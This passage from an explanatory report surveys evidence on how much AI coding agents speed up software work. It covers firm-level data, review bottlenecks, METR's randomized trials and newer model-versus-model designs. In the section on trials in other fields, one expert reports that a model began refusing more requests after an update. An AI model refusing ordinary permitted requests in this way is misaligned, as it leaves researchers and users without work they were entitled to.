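| Finished tickets and finished projects in Jira | Small, not significant | Small, not significant; a rise above 12% is ruled out |

Agents clearly led to more code, but Chen and Stratton couldn't detect more finished work, though they also couldn't rule out an 8% rise in finished tickets. To check whether larger tickets were hiding an increase in output, they used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average predicted length didn't change. Some of the extra code may have gone into work that nobody opens a ticket for, such as internal dashboards and small repairs.

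Productivity also depends on how many people do the work. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, but for engineers they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. The number of engineers could therefore have fallen by 10%, which would make a firm that finished the same number of tickets 11% more productive per engineer.

Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November. The new version covers 445 million work events from 655 firms, up to August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

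### Why firms show smaller gains than people

Individual and firm-level studies remove different kinds of selection. Neither type of study depends on which tasks people give the agent, because both count all of a person's output, whether the person or the agent produced it.

| Comparison | Choices that no longer bias the estimate | Choices that still can |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in a usage log | None | Which tasks, which people and when |
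| A person before and after adopting | Which tasks go to the agent | When a person adopts, and whether that person's work was about to change |
| One person's weeks with more and less use | Which tasks go to the agent, and lasting differences between people | Which weeks |
| A firm before and after adopting | Which tasks go to the agent, and which employees use it | When a firm adopts, and whether its business was about to change |

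A firm-level estimate averages the effect of access over all employees, including those who never open the tool. Suppose 40% of a firm's engineers use agents and each of them opens 50% more pull requests. If all the engineers started at the same level and the others don't change, the firm's total rises by 0.4 × 50% = 20%. Chen and Stratton say this dilution is probably why their estimates are at the lower end of recent work.

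However, dilution can't explain the gap between code and finished work. If only half the engineers used agents, the 23% gain in pull requests would correspond to 46% per user, and the 12% limit on the gain in finished tickets to 24%, which is still about half the gain in pull requests.

Comparing individual engineers can mislead when one engineer's agent affects a colleague's output, an effect that firm totals include. Suppose two engineers each merge 10 pull requests a week. One gets an agent and merges 14, while the other has to review the extra code and merges 8. An analyst who uses the second engineer as the comparison estimates a gain of 4 + 2 = 6 pull requests, or 60%, but the pair's total has risen only 10%, from 20 to 22. The size of this error depends on the workplace. Heilman and colleagues' placebo test on teammates suggests that it had little effect on their result.

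The samples also differ. The developers in Demirer and colleagues' data work on public code, many of them only occasionally, and hobby projects have fewer meetings and approvals to slow them down than company projects do. That alone could explain much of the gap between their 109% rise in commits and Chen and Stratton's 20%.

### How a faster stage creates a queue at the next

Software passes through several stages, from writing code to review to release, and an agent may speed up only some of them. Pass-through is the share of a gain at one stage that reaches the next. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and received more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

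Limited review time can reduce or erase the gain from agents. Suppose a team opens 100 pull requests a week and has time to review 110. Agents raise the number opened by 23%, to 123. The team can merge only 110, a gain of 10%, and the queue grows by 13 every week. After eight weeks, 104 pull requests are in the queue, so a new one waits most of a week for review. If each review also takes 10% longer because the code is less familiar, the team can review only 100 a week and merges no more than it did before agents.

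Each developer's session log would still show a large and real saving in time spent writing code. The extra work falls on the reviewers, who may not have used an agent that week. The team could recover part of the gain by spending the saved time on reviewing. It could also do so by reviewing less carefully, but Xia and Miller linked that to heavier maintenance later.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the effect at each of six stages. A release is a packaged version of the software that people can install.

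| Stage | Autocomplete | Pass-through model | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | (starting point) | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The model column comes from a formula in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as checking and deciding. If output at one stage grows by a factor G while human effort at the next stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

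G′ = [θ·G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues chose the values that fit the autocomplete results best, θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which give ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so files should grow by a factor of (0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3), or about 1.54. Replacing 3.28 with 1.54 in the formula gives the factor for commits, and the same step is repeated for each later stage up to releases.

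With σ this low, extra code adds little unless people also spend more time on the later stages. Even unlimited code would raise the number of changed files by only 59% and releases by about 9.5%, barely more than the 9.1% the model gives for autocomplete. Interactive agents did better than that at every stage, which suggests they also speed up some of the later work, for instance by summarising a change for the reviewer.

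The formula is a loose description rather than a measurement. It fits two adjustable numbers to only five results, and it holds human effort fixed when people would shift their time toward the slowest stage. Padding could also explain part of the drop between lines and commits. Demirer and colleagues reply that padding wouldn't affect counts of pull requests or releases, and that developers didn't start splitting their work into smaller commits.

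The release figures are the least certain. They cover only developers who had already published a release in the weeks before adoption, which excludes most of the sample, and a project started with an agent may need more than 30 weeks to reach its users. The gain also varies by tool, with releases rising by 29% among Claude Code adopters but by only about 1% among adopters of Copilot's interactive agent and 0.2% among Codex adopters. The last two increases are not significantly different from zero.

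Releasing more software doesn't mean that more people use it. Demirer and colleagues found that Apple's App Store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month between 2023 and early 2025, and roughly 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed about the same, while the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. These counts have no comparison group, so only their timing connects them with agents. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

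## What have randomized trials of AI assistance found?

Randomized trials avoid the main weakness of before-and-after comparisons because randomization spreads busy periods about equally between work with AI and work without it. Their results still vary widely. Programmers in one trial finished a task in 56% less time with AI, while developers in another took 19% longer with it. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers randomized, whom they recruited and which tools existed at the time.

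### Randomizing tasks or randomizing people

In the first design, people list the tasks they plan to do, and a coin flip for each task decides whether they may use AI on it. The researcher compares the average times for the two sets of tasks. Everyone does tasks under both conditions, so differences in skill cancel out and a small number of people can be enough.

This design estimates how permission to use AI changes the time developers spend on tasks they already planned to do. Developers list the tasks before the coin flip, so switching to different tasks because AI is available can't inflate the result, but the trial also doesn't measure any value from new kinds of work. The estimate can be wrong if one task affects another. Suppose tasks take 60 minutes by hand and 40 with AI, and what a developer learns from the agent cuts the tasks done by hand to 50 minutes. The measured saving is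 then 20%, when the agent actually saved 33%. If the developer instead accepts code without reading it and later struggles with that part of the program, the tasks done by hand take longer and the agent looks better than it is. Time is also hard to assign when a developer does a no-AI task by hand while an agent runs on another task, because the same half-hour is spent on both.

In the second design, researchers randomly choose who gets the tool and measure everything participants produce over weeks or months. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, gave half of 7,137 office workers an AI tool inside the programs they already used and followed them for six months. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial of this type with Claude Code and 400 social scientists. A person's total output reflects learning,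 new kinds of tasks and work done in parallel, so this design estimates how access to the tool affects the whole job.

People's output varies a lot, though, so the second design needs many more people. The outcome is usually a count, such as the number of pull requests, which can rise even if people do no more useful work. Spillovers are another problem, because a worker without the tool can ask a colleague who has it for help, or may have to review that colleague's extra code. Researchers can reduce spillovers by randomizing whole groups that work together. In *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a registered trial at a large technology company, all the employees who dealt with a given customer were in the same group.

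### Early trials of GitHub Copilot

In the best-known early laboratory experiment, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, as *Echoes of AI* (2025) recounts. Those with Copilot, which then mainly offered autocomplete, finished in about 56% less time. Few working developers get tasks like this one. Becker and colleagues point out that the programmers could see the tests their server had to pass, and that the model's training data probably included many similar servers.

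Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analyzed three trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 firm gave a random subset of their developers a code-completion assistant. The trials included 4,867 developers in total. According to the published version, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, developers who used the assistant completed 26.08% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3%, which gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it. Gains also varied by company, and *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests a week at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture.

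The 26% describes developers who used the assistant, and not everyone with access did. The standard way to estimate the effect of use from the effect of an offer is

effect of use = effect of the offer / (share using it in the offered group − share using it in the other group).

Suppose 60% of the developers offered the tool use it, 10% of the others also use it, and the offered group completes 13% more tasks. The effect of use is 13% / (0.6 − 0.1) = 26%. This assumes that the offer changes output only through use of the tool, and it applies to people whose use depended on the offer. The 13% matters more to a manager deciding whether to buy licences for everyone.

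The laboratory and company results are hard to combine because the laboratory results are minutes spent on a fixed task, while the company results are counts of finished work. Such differences in measurement are common. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed studies of coding assistants and counted 187 different measures related to productivity. A single study typically used five. They conclude that the tools can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for all settings.

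### METR's trial with experienced developers

In METR's 2025 trial, sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they usually recorded their screens. The time for each task included any corrections made after code review.

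Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the regression

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log(forecast without AI) + error,

where T is the time the task took and AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed it and 0 otherwise. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. Including the forecast removes some of the noise from differences in difficulty, and it can't introduce bias because developers made it before the coin flip.

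Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39% longer). Almost nobody expected this. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts for predictions. The predictions below are converted to times for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 |
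| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The evidence for this gap is stronger than the evidence for the exact slowdown. METR (2025) points out that one end of the interval for the slowdown is close to zero, but the whole interval is far from what developers believed. Even if AI had slowed them by only 2%, their estimate after the study would still have been off by 22 percentage points. METR also expects the gap to hold in more settings than the 19% slowdown does.

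This result weakens the case for checking a usage log against people's own estimates. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take long, but they got the direction of AI's effect wrong. The people who estimated how long tasks would take without AI, to check METR's model judge, could have made the same kind of mistake.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five.

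- **Too much optimism.** Developers were free to ignore AI, so in principle it shouldn't have cost them time. But they thought it was helping, so they kept using it.
- **Familiarity.** The developers already knew most of what they needed, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best. One developer, new to a Git feature, thought that AI had saved three hours on it.
- **Large, old projects.** The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code, and developers said that AI did worse in complicated code.
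- **Unreliable output.** Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. More than half said they often had to make major changes to AI code.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** The AI didn't know things about the project that its maintainers had never written down, such as which odd cases the code must keep supporting.

Screen recordings support parts of this account. METR's staff labelled 143 hours of video in segments of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking up information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it took 4%. Becker and colleagues treat the five explanations as suggestive, because splitting 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves little data in each.

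The first explanation also matters for the Roy model, in which people use AI where they expect it to save time. These developers chose when to use AI, but they were wrong about how much time it saved, so they were not selecting tasks by its actual time savings. Logs of their sessions would have contained many tasks that AI made slower.

### How far the result can be trusted

The developers worked on code they knew unusually well, and METR asked them to split big jobs into tasks of two hours or less. These conditions limit where the 19% slowdown applies but don't invalidate it for these developers and tasks. Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

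Lack of practice is a more serious objection, because only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Developers with and without that experience slowed down by similar amounts, and the slowdown didn't clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR they'd had over 100 hours of earlier experience, and adding their tasks brings the estimated effect of AI for the experienced users to about zero. Two developers are too few to show how expertise changes the effect.

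The sample was also small, with only sixteen developers. The original interval already included slowdowns as small as 2%, and it became somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues accounted for sampling both developers and tasks. The data are therefore good evidence against a large speedup for this group, but weaker evidence that AI slowed the group down at all.

Other checks turned up little that would overturn the result. In the recordings that METR labelled, developers broke the rules on 3 of 54 tasks where AI was forbidden. On the same tasks, the slowdown was 25% using times from the recordings and 24% using times the developers reported. Some tasks were still awaiting review at the end, but even very lopsided assumptions about how long their corrections would take gave a slowdown of 14% to 23%.

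The trial's most important limit is that it tested tools from early 2025. Most of the work took place in February and March of that year, when coding agents were new and much weaker than they are now. The trial can't show how much time today's agents save or add, and by early 2026 METR itself thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than its first trial had found.

### A participant's account

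Domenic Denicola, the maintainer of jsdom, a program that imitates much of a web browser, contributed 19 tasks and described the experience on domenic.me. He could use AI on nine of them, chosen by coin flips. The work took 31.25 hours over a month of weekends.

Two of the AI tasks took much longer than forecast. An investigation of slow tests took 4 hours and 7 minutes instead of 30 minutes, and a batch of new tests took 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of an hour. Denicola wondered at first whether METR had been unlucky with the coin flips. But forecasts had been too high for some tasks and too low for others, both with and without AI, and Denicola decided to trust the average over many tasks more than second thoughts about a few.

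Denicola's account explains how AI could feel fast while being slow. Getting the agent to write dozens of similar tests without help became a kind of game, more fun than typing them. But the agent didn't follow the project's style, got stuck fixing trivial errors and had to be restarted, whereas on the tasks without AI Denicola simply wrote code. The agent also did poorly at turning web standards into code, and one model repeatedly produced a constant that the standard doesn't contain.

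Denicola doubts that inexperience explains much of the result, since the agent was easy to learn. The recordings may matter more, because participants who knew someone would watch found it hard to drift away from the work. If AI's main benefit outside a trial is getting people to start dull tasks at all, a trial with recorded, paid hours would miss it. Denicola also thinks running many agents in parallel is the best hope for real savings, but the trial didn't test this because participants worked on one task at a time.

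### Trials of agents

Few completed trials compare agents with no AI at all. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest, in which Alibaba tested a customer service agent on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024. The trial randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent and 345 to work without it. The agent handled standard problems, which made up less than 10% of all chats. Supervising workers could take over from the agent at any point, and they also handled other chats alone.

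Chats became shorter on average, and customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem within a week. But ratings fell substantially for the kinds of chat that the agent handled. Workers did well when they took over a chat because the agent had hit a technical limit, but poorly when the customer was already frustrated, partly because they put in less effort in those cases. Alibaba paid workers per chat for these chats, without the quality bonus it applied to the others, which may have given workers less reason to try.

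Chats that the agent didn't handle improved because workers with an agent switched away from them less often. A log of the agent's own sessions would show the shorter chats and lower ratings but not this gain. Across all chats, service got faster with no material change in quality. The agent dates from 2024, so its ratings are a poor guide to those of current agents, but this spillover can happen with any agent that frees up workers' attention.

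*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) tested Figma Make, which builds design prototypes from a conversation. All four researchers work at Figma, which sells the tool. They gave 50 designers and 50 product managers three standard design tasks, with or without the tool. Among the people who finished, those with the tool took about 20% less time, and product managers gained more than designers.

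Comparing only the people who finish a task can bias a randomized trial, because AI can change who finishes. Suppose five people would need 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 minutes without AI, and everyone gives up after 45. Three finish, in 30 minutes on average. If AI cuts everyone's time by 20%, a fourth person finishes and the average is 28 minutes. The apparent saving is 7%, but the true saving is 20%. The bias can also go the other way if the tool leads some people who are struggling to give up.

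*Code with Me or for Me?*, a 2025 trial by Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, compared a coding agent with Copilot. RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* reports that 20 experienced Copilot users who were new to agents tried both tools in random order. The agent reduced their effort and helped with some tasks they might not have finished otherwise, though they didn't always understand what it was doing. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't measure T0. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with the company that makes the agent.

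*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026) reports a trial from Anthropic's fellowship programme in which 52 programmers completed two short tasks with a Python library they had never used. One group had a chat assistant, not an agent, that could write correct code for both tasks. That group wasn't significantly faster (p = 0.391), partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, and it scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz about the library.

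A pilot with 20 people found a significant time saving, but the people without AI lost time on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin therefore gave everyone syntax hints in the main study, which found no significant saving. The saving in such a trial thus depends on what help the comparison group has. The 35-minute limit may also have reduced the measured difference, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

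The quiz result shows that what people learn, or fail to learn, can bias a trial that randomizes tasks. If using AI on some tasks leaves a developer knowing less, later tasks without AI take longer, and AI seems to save more time than it does.

Results from larger trials are still to come. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, randomized 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company to no AI, a weaker model or a stronger one for a day in August 2026. Time is fixed, so the trial measures how much of 14 programming tasks each person completes correctly. The program's source code has never been online, which answers the objection to the web-server task. But the researchers dropped every task that the strongest model solved on its first try, so the trial will probably understate how much AI helps with easy work. They also assign no non-programmers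 to work without AI and instead set their no-AI score to zero, so for them the comparison with no AI rests on an assumption. A longer trial, *Creating AI Coworkers* (2026), will follow employees of a large consulting firm until July 2027.

### Why "AI allowed" differs from a session

METR's trial randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task, but did not require them to use it. In the labelled recordings, they used no AI in 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed. The 19% slowdown therefore estimates the effect of access to AI on the listed tasks, including those where developers had access but didn't use it.

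For the hypothetical worker who gave the agent only the best 20 of 100 tasks, a trial that randomly allowed or barred the agent would find a saving of about 15% across all the tasks, while the session logs would show 75% on those 20.

If researchers also record where people used AI, they can estimate the effect of using it by dividing the effect of access by the share of tasks on which people used it. Dividing the 19% slowdown in METR's trial this way gives a slowdown of about 23% on the tasks where developers used AI. This estimate is rough because the share comes from 44 recordings and the calculation treats all tasks as equally long.

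Even then, the trial and a log measure slightly different things. The trial timed each task until it was finished, including corrections after review, while a logged session ends when the developer closes the conversation. The trial also covered every AI tool the developer chose, while a log usually covers one.

Trials also differ in which tools the comparison group can use. METR banned all generative AI, even autocomplete, on some tasks, so its baseline, like the one in a model judge's estimates, is an engineer working without AI. In a company trial, people without the new tool may still use a chatbot or an older assistant, so the trial estimates only what the new tool adds, as in Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents.

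## Why is it becoming harder to run trials without AI?

A trial that measures how much time AI saves needs people who will do some of their work without it. By late 2025, METR was struggling to find enough of them for its second trial of developer productivity. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the trial's results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they considered them unreliable.

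### METR's second trial

The trial began in August 2025. As in the first trial, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. Ten of the original sixteen developers came back, and METR recruited another 47 from a wider mix of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

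The results below are for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Group | Minutes with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 119 | 102 to 139 |
| Returning developers, second trial | 82 | 62 to 109 |
| New developers, second trial | 96 | 85 to 109 |

Returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new ones 4% less, but both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference. For work that takes 100 minutes without AI, the time with AI fell from 119 minutes in the original study to 82 for returning developers. That drop can't be attributed to better tools alone, because the 119 covers all sixteen original developers and the 82 covers only the ten who agreed to return for a third of the pay. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "very weak evidence" for how much more.

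### Missing people and missing tasks

METR has doubts mainly because more developers refused to take part, as they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The trial therefore lost the people who expected the most from AI, which probably makes the measured saving too small. The size of the error depends on whether those people really gain more. One developer from the first trial hesitated to return partly because "I really like using AI!", but people can like a tool that doesn't save them time. Domenic Denicola enjoyed getting an agent to write tests in the first trial, even though the work took far longer than forecast.

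Of the participating developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

The worker with 100 tasks gave the agent only the 20 on which it saved the most time. If the worker withholds those 20 from a trial, the other 80 take an hour each whether or not the trial allows AI, and the trial measures no gain.

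METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for both problems, and that the pay cut contributed. Suppose a developer values their time at $100 an hour and submits the task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If the coin flip lands on no AI, the developer works 18 extra hours. Being paid $150 an hour for those hours leaves the developer $900 better off, and being paid $50 an hour leaves them $900 worse off. At the lower rate, the loss grows with the time AI would have saved, so developers have the strongest reason to withhold the tasks on which AI helps most.

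### Problems after the coin flip

Developers who refuse to join a trial or hold back a task do so before tasks are randomly assigned to the AI or no-AI group. The remaining tasks in the two groups are still comparable, so the estimate is fair for those tasks and wrong only for the missing ones. If a developer drops a task after assignment, the groups stop being comparable. In METR's trial, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks.

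This can even reverse the result. Suppose three tasks would take 30, 60 and 240 minutes by hand, and AI halves each of those times. The averages are 110 minutes without AI and 55 with it. If developers give up on the longest task whenever AI is forbidden, the no-AI average falls to 45 minutes, and tasks seem to take 22% longer with AI. Adjusting for developers' forecasts, as METR did in its first trial, corrects this bias if developers expected the abandoned task to be long, but not if it turned out harder than they expected.

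Some developers told METR that their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for example in the quality of the code or the number of tests. The trial could therefore understate how much faster they would have produced the same change with AI, if they used it to write more tests, or overstate the speedup, if their code was sloppier.

Agents also make it hard for developers to report how long a task took. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, or 20 minutes of attention and 40 minutes of waiting with an agent. A developer who does other work during the wait but reports the time from start to finish will report 60 minutes, which hides the saving. A developer who watches the screen during the wait but reports only 20 minutes overstates the saving.

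Finally, some developers said they now attempt different kinds of tasks that suit agents better. Randomization can't correct for this, because developers make that choice before they list their tasks. When such tasks enter a trial, the time saved on them can overstate the gain in value, as it does for new tasks in general.

METR considers these later problems less severe than the missing people and tasks, and concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true saving for these developers. That seems right, because the missing people and tasks both remove work on which people expected to save a lot of time. But this assumes those expectations were at least roughly correct, and in the first trial developers expected AI to save them time when it was slowing them down.

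### How much could the missing tasks change the result?

METR's public data include the forecasts that developers made before each coin flip, which allow a partial check. An outside analyst split the tasks by forecast and found that AI cut the time by 12% where developers had expected to save at least an hour, by 5% on the other tasks, and by about 6% overall. So the forecasts seem to predict the real savings to some extent. But the evidence is weak, because the analyst gave no margins of error and chose the one-hour cut-off partly for the larger difference it produced.

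The analyst then assumed that the trial had lost half of the tasks and half of the developers, and estimated what the result might have been without those losses.

1. The missing tasks would have savings 7 percentage points higher than the observed ones, which is the gap between 12% and 5%. Averaging 6% and 13% gives about 10%.
2. The missing developers would resemble the one with the largest estimated saving in the trial, 25%. Adding the same allowance for missing tasks raises this to about 28%.
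3. Averaging the two results gives roughly 20%.

The analyst chose these assumptions to favor a large effect and says that no method can truly correct for missing data. But 20% isn't an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that the missing tasks are only slightly better suited to AI than the observed ones. On the task that takes 2 hours instead of 20, AI saves 90% of the time.

A simple formula shows how much the missing tasks could matter. The regression averages the logarithms of task times, so if a share m of tasks is missing and AI cuts the time on those by g, the full result would be

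overall saving = 1 − 0.94^(1 − m) × (1 − g)^m.

The 0.94 comes from the 6% saving on the observed tasks.

| Share of tasks missing | Missing tasks save 20% | Missing tasks save 50% | Missing tasks save 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 7% | 11% | 21% |
| 20% | 9% | 17% | 40% |
| 50% | 13% | 31% | 69% |

METR's survey measured how many developers held tasks back, but not how many tasks each one withheld. If 40% of developers each withheld a fifth of their tasks, 8% of tasks would be missing, as in the top row. The table leaves out missing developers, and including them could raise the saving further. In a future trial, researchers could narrow the range by asking developers to list the tasks they withhold, with a forecast for each.

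### The same problem in other fields

People other than developers are also hard to study without AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run trials or similar studies of how access to AI changes people's performance. Many of the studies were about biology, and seven tested whether AI could help someone cause harm.

The experts found it hard to decide what people in the comparison group should be allowed to use. Some studies give them ordinary internet search, while others give them a human expert or different software. One expert pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, so the comparison always includes some earlier tool.

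It's also hard to stop people in the no-AI group from using AI. Another expert contrasted this with clinical trials, where people who don't receive a drug usually can't get it elsewhere. Cheating makes AI look less useful than it is. If AI halves the time for a 60-minute task but people secretly use it on a fifth of the no-AI tasks, the no-AI average falls to 54 minutes and the measured saving is 44% instead of 50%. To reduce cheating, the experts suggested lending participants restricted laptops, monitoring their AI use, and letting them admit to cheating afterwards without penalty.

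Long trials are also harder to run because companies update their models partway through. One expert said the same model started refusing more requests after an update that the researchers couldn't undo. If everyone gets the update at the same time, the trial is still fair, but it tests a changing product rather than a single model. Short trials mostly avoid this problem, but Paskov and colleagues note that they are less representative of how people use AI over months of real work.

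Even people who agree to work without AI may no longer be good at it. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If people who rely on agents get slower at working by hand, a trial in 2026 will find a larger time saving than a comparison with how they worked before agents existed. The larger figure is right for an employer who wants to know what would happen if the agents stopped working tomorrow, but it overstates how much agents have added since 2022.

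### What could replace a no-AI group?

METR's post lists several other ways to study productivity, and each keeps some of these problems.

People may agree to a short, intensive trial, working without AI for a day or a week, if the pay is high enough. But if 800 tasks take two hours each, paying $150 an hour instead of $50 raises the cost from $80,000 to $240,000. Short trials also leave out long projects and whatever people learn over time.

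**Randomizing people.** If chance decides whether each person uses AI for all their tasks or for none, nobody gains by holding back particular tasks. But METR expects more people to refuse to take part, since someone willing to do half their tasks without AI may not risk having to do them all without it. People can also quit once they learn that they are in the no-AI group, which makes the two groups less comparable. In addition, differences between people no longer cancel out. Suppose 57 developers split into two groups, AI makes no difference, and the developers' typical times have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. Even if the trial measured each person's typical time exactly, the 95% interval for AI's effect would run from about 23% less time to 30% more. Records of how fast people worked before the trial would narrow that interval.

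Surveys can include people who refuse to work without AI. METR's 2026 survey also asked how people divide their working time among activities and how much they use AI for each, which an AI company's logs don't record. But respondents still have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI.

METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates, describes Amy Deng's study of Claude Code transcripts as a test of whether transcripts could be an alternative way to estimate uplift. Nobody has to give up AI to appear in a log, so logs include the heaviest users and the tasks they would have withheld from a trial. Logs leave out the work people do without AI, so their selection bias tends to be opposite to a trial's. METR also mentions aggregate statistics, such as Claude Code writing about 4% of commits on GitHub. That figure helps measure how widely people use the agent but not how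 much time they save.

METR builds tasks to measure what AI agents can do without a person. These tasks need no human comparison group, but an agent's output may pass an automatic test and still need a lot of human work. In March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports.

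**Fixed tasks.** Researchers can give everyone the same tasks, so nobody can withhold the ones that suit AI, but the result then applies only to similar tasks. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests estimating how long each task in a set would take without AI, and timing people who do them with the latest agents. For example, a basic JavaScript interpreter might take 80 hours by hand. The proposal estimates that a study of 50 tasks, each taking about an hour with AI, would cost around $10,000 per new model, or perhaps ten times that for specialist work.

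The cost is low because nobody does the tasks without AI. At the $200 an hour that the $10,000 implies, timing one person on the interpreter without AI would cost $16,000, more than the whole round of tests with AI. T0, the time a task takes without AI, is therefore an estimate, as it is with a model judge. If the interpreter really takes 40 hours without AI instead of 80, the uplift is half as large. But the ratio between two models' uplifts doesn't depend on T0, because every round uses the same T0.

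### Comparing two models instead

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of a design that doesn't require estimating how long the work would take without AI. METR published it on November 30 as a note, which went through less review than its main research. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further on new data.

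Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times (8/4.4). In an invented example, the script takes an hour to run at the start, and people with Opus 4.6 cut this to 20 minutes in their eight hours. The researchers then look for when people with Fable 5 also reach 20 minutes. The 1.8 is a ratio of human working hours, so it doesn't mean that the final script ran 1.8 times as fast.

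This design avoids several of the problems in METR's second trial. Nobody has to work without AI, participants don't choose their tasks, and the time limit covers only active time, so waiting for an agent doesn't count. Time limits also make unfinished work less of a problem, because each participant has some result to compare at every point. Researchers could also hide which model each person is using, which is rarely possible when the alternative is no AI.

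The speedup depends on the task and on the performance level at which the researchers compare the groups. People with Fable 5 might reach Opus 4.6's two-hour result in 30 minutes, which would be a fourfold speedup from the same data. Making a script faster has a clear numerical goal that an agent can check itself, so the gain could be smaller on research where the hard part is deciding what to try.

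The comparison also doesn't reveal how much either model helps compared with no AI. If T is the human time needed to reach the same result, then

T(no AI)/T(Fable 5) = T(no AI)/T(Opus 4.6) × T(Opus 4.6)/T(Fable 5).

The pilot measured only the last ratio, 1.8, so the uplift from Fable 5 over no AI depends on the unknown uplift from Opus 4.6.

| If Opus 4.6's uplift over no AI is | Fable 5's uplift over no AI is |
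|---|---|
| 0.5 (it doubles the time) | 0.9 |
| 1 (no effect) | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 9 |

The top row is unlikely for this task, but the comparison doesn't rule it out. METR's first trial can't provide the missing ratio because it used different models and tasks.

The ratio between each model and the one before it is enough to answer some questions, such as whether new models are speeding up research more than earlier ones did. Researchers could also estimate the uplift of every later model by running a single trial against no AI at the start and multiplying its result by the ratios that follow. That works only if the tasks, the participants and the level of performance stay comparable from one trial to the next. Errors also build up, so if each ratio could be off by a factor of 1.3 in either direction and the errors are independent, the product of four ratios could be off by a factor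 of about 1.7.

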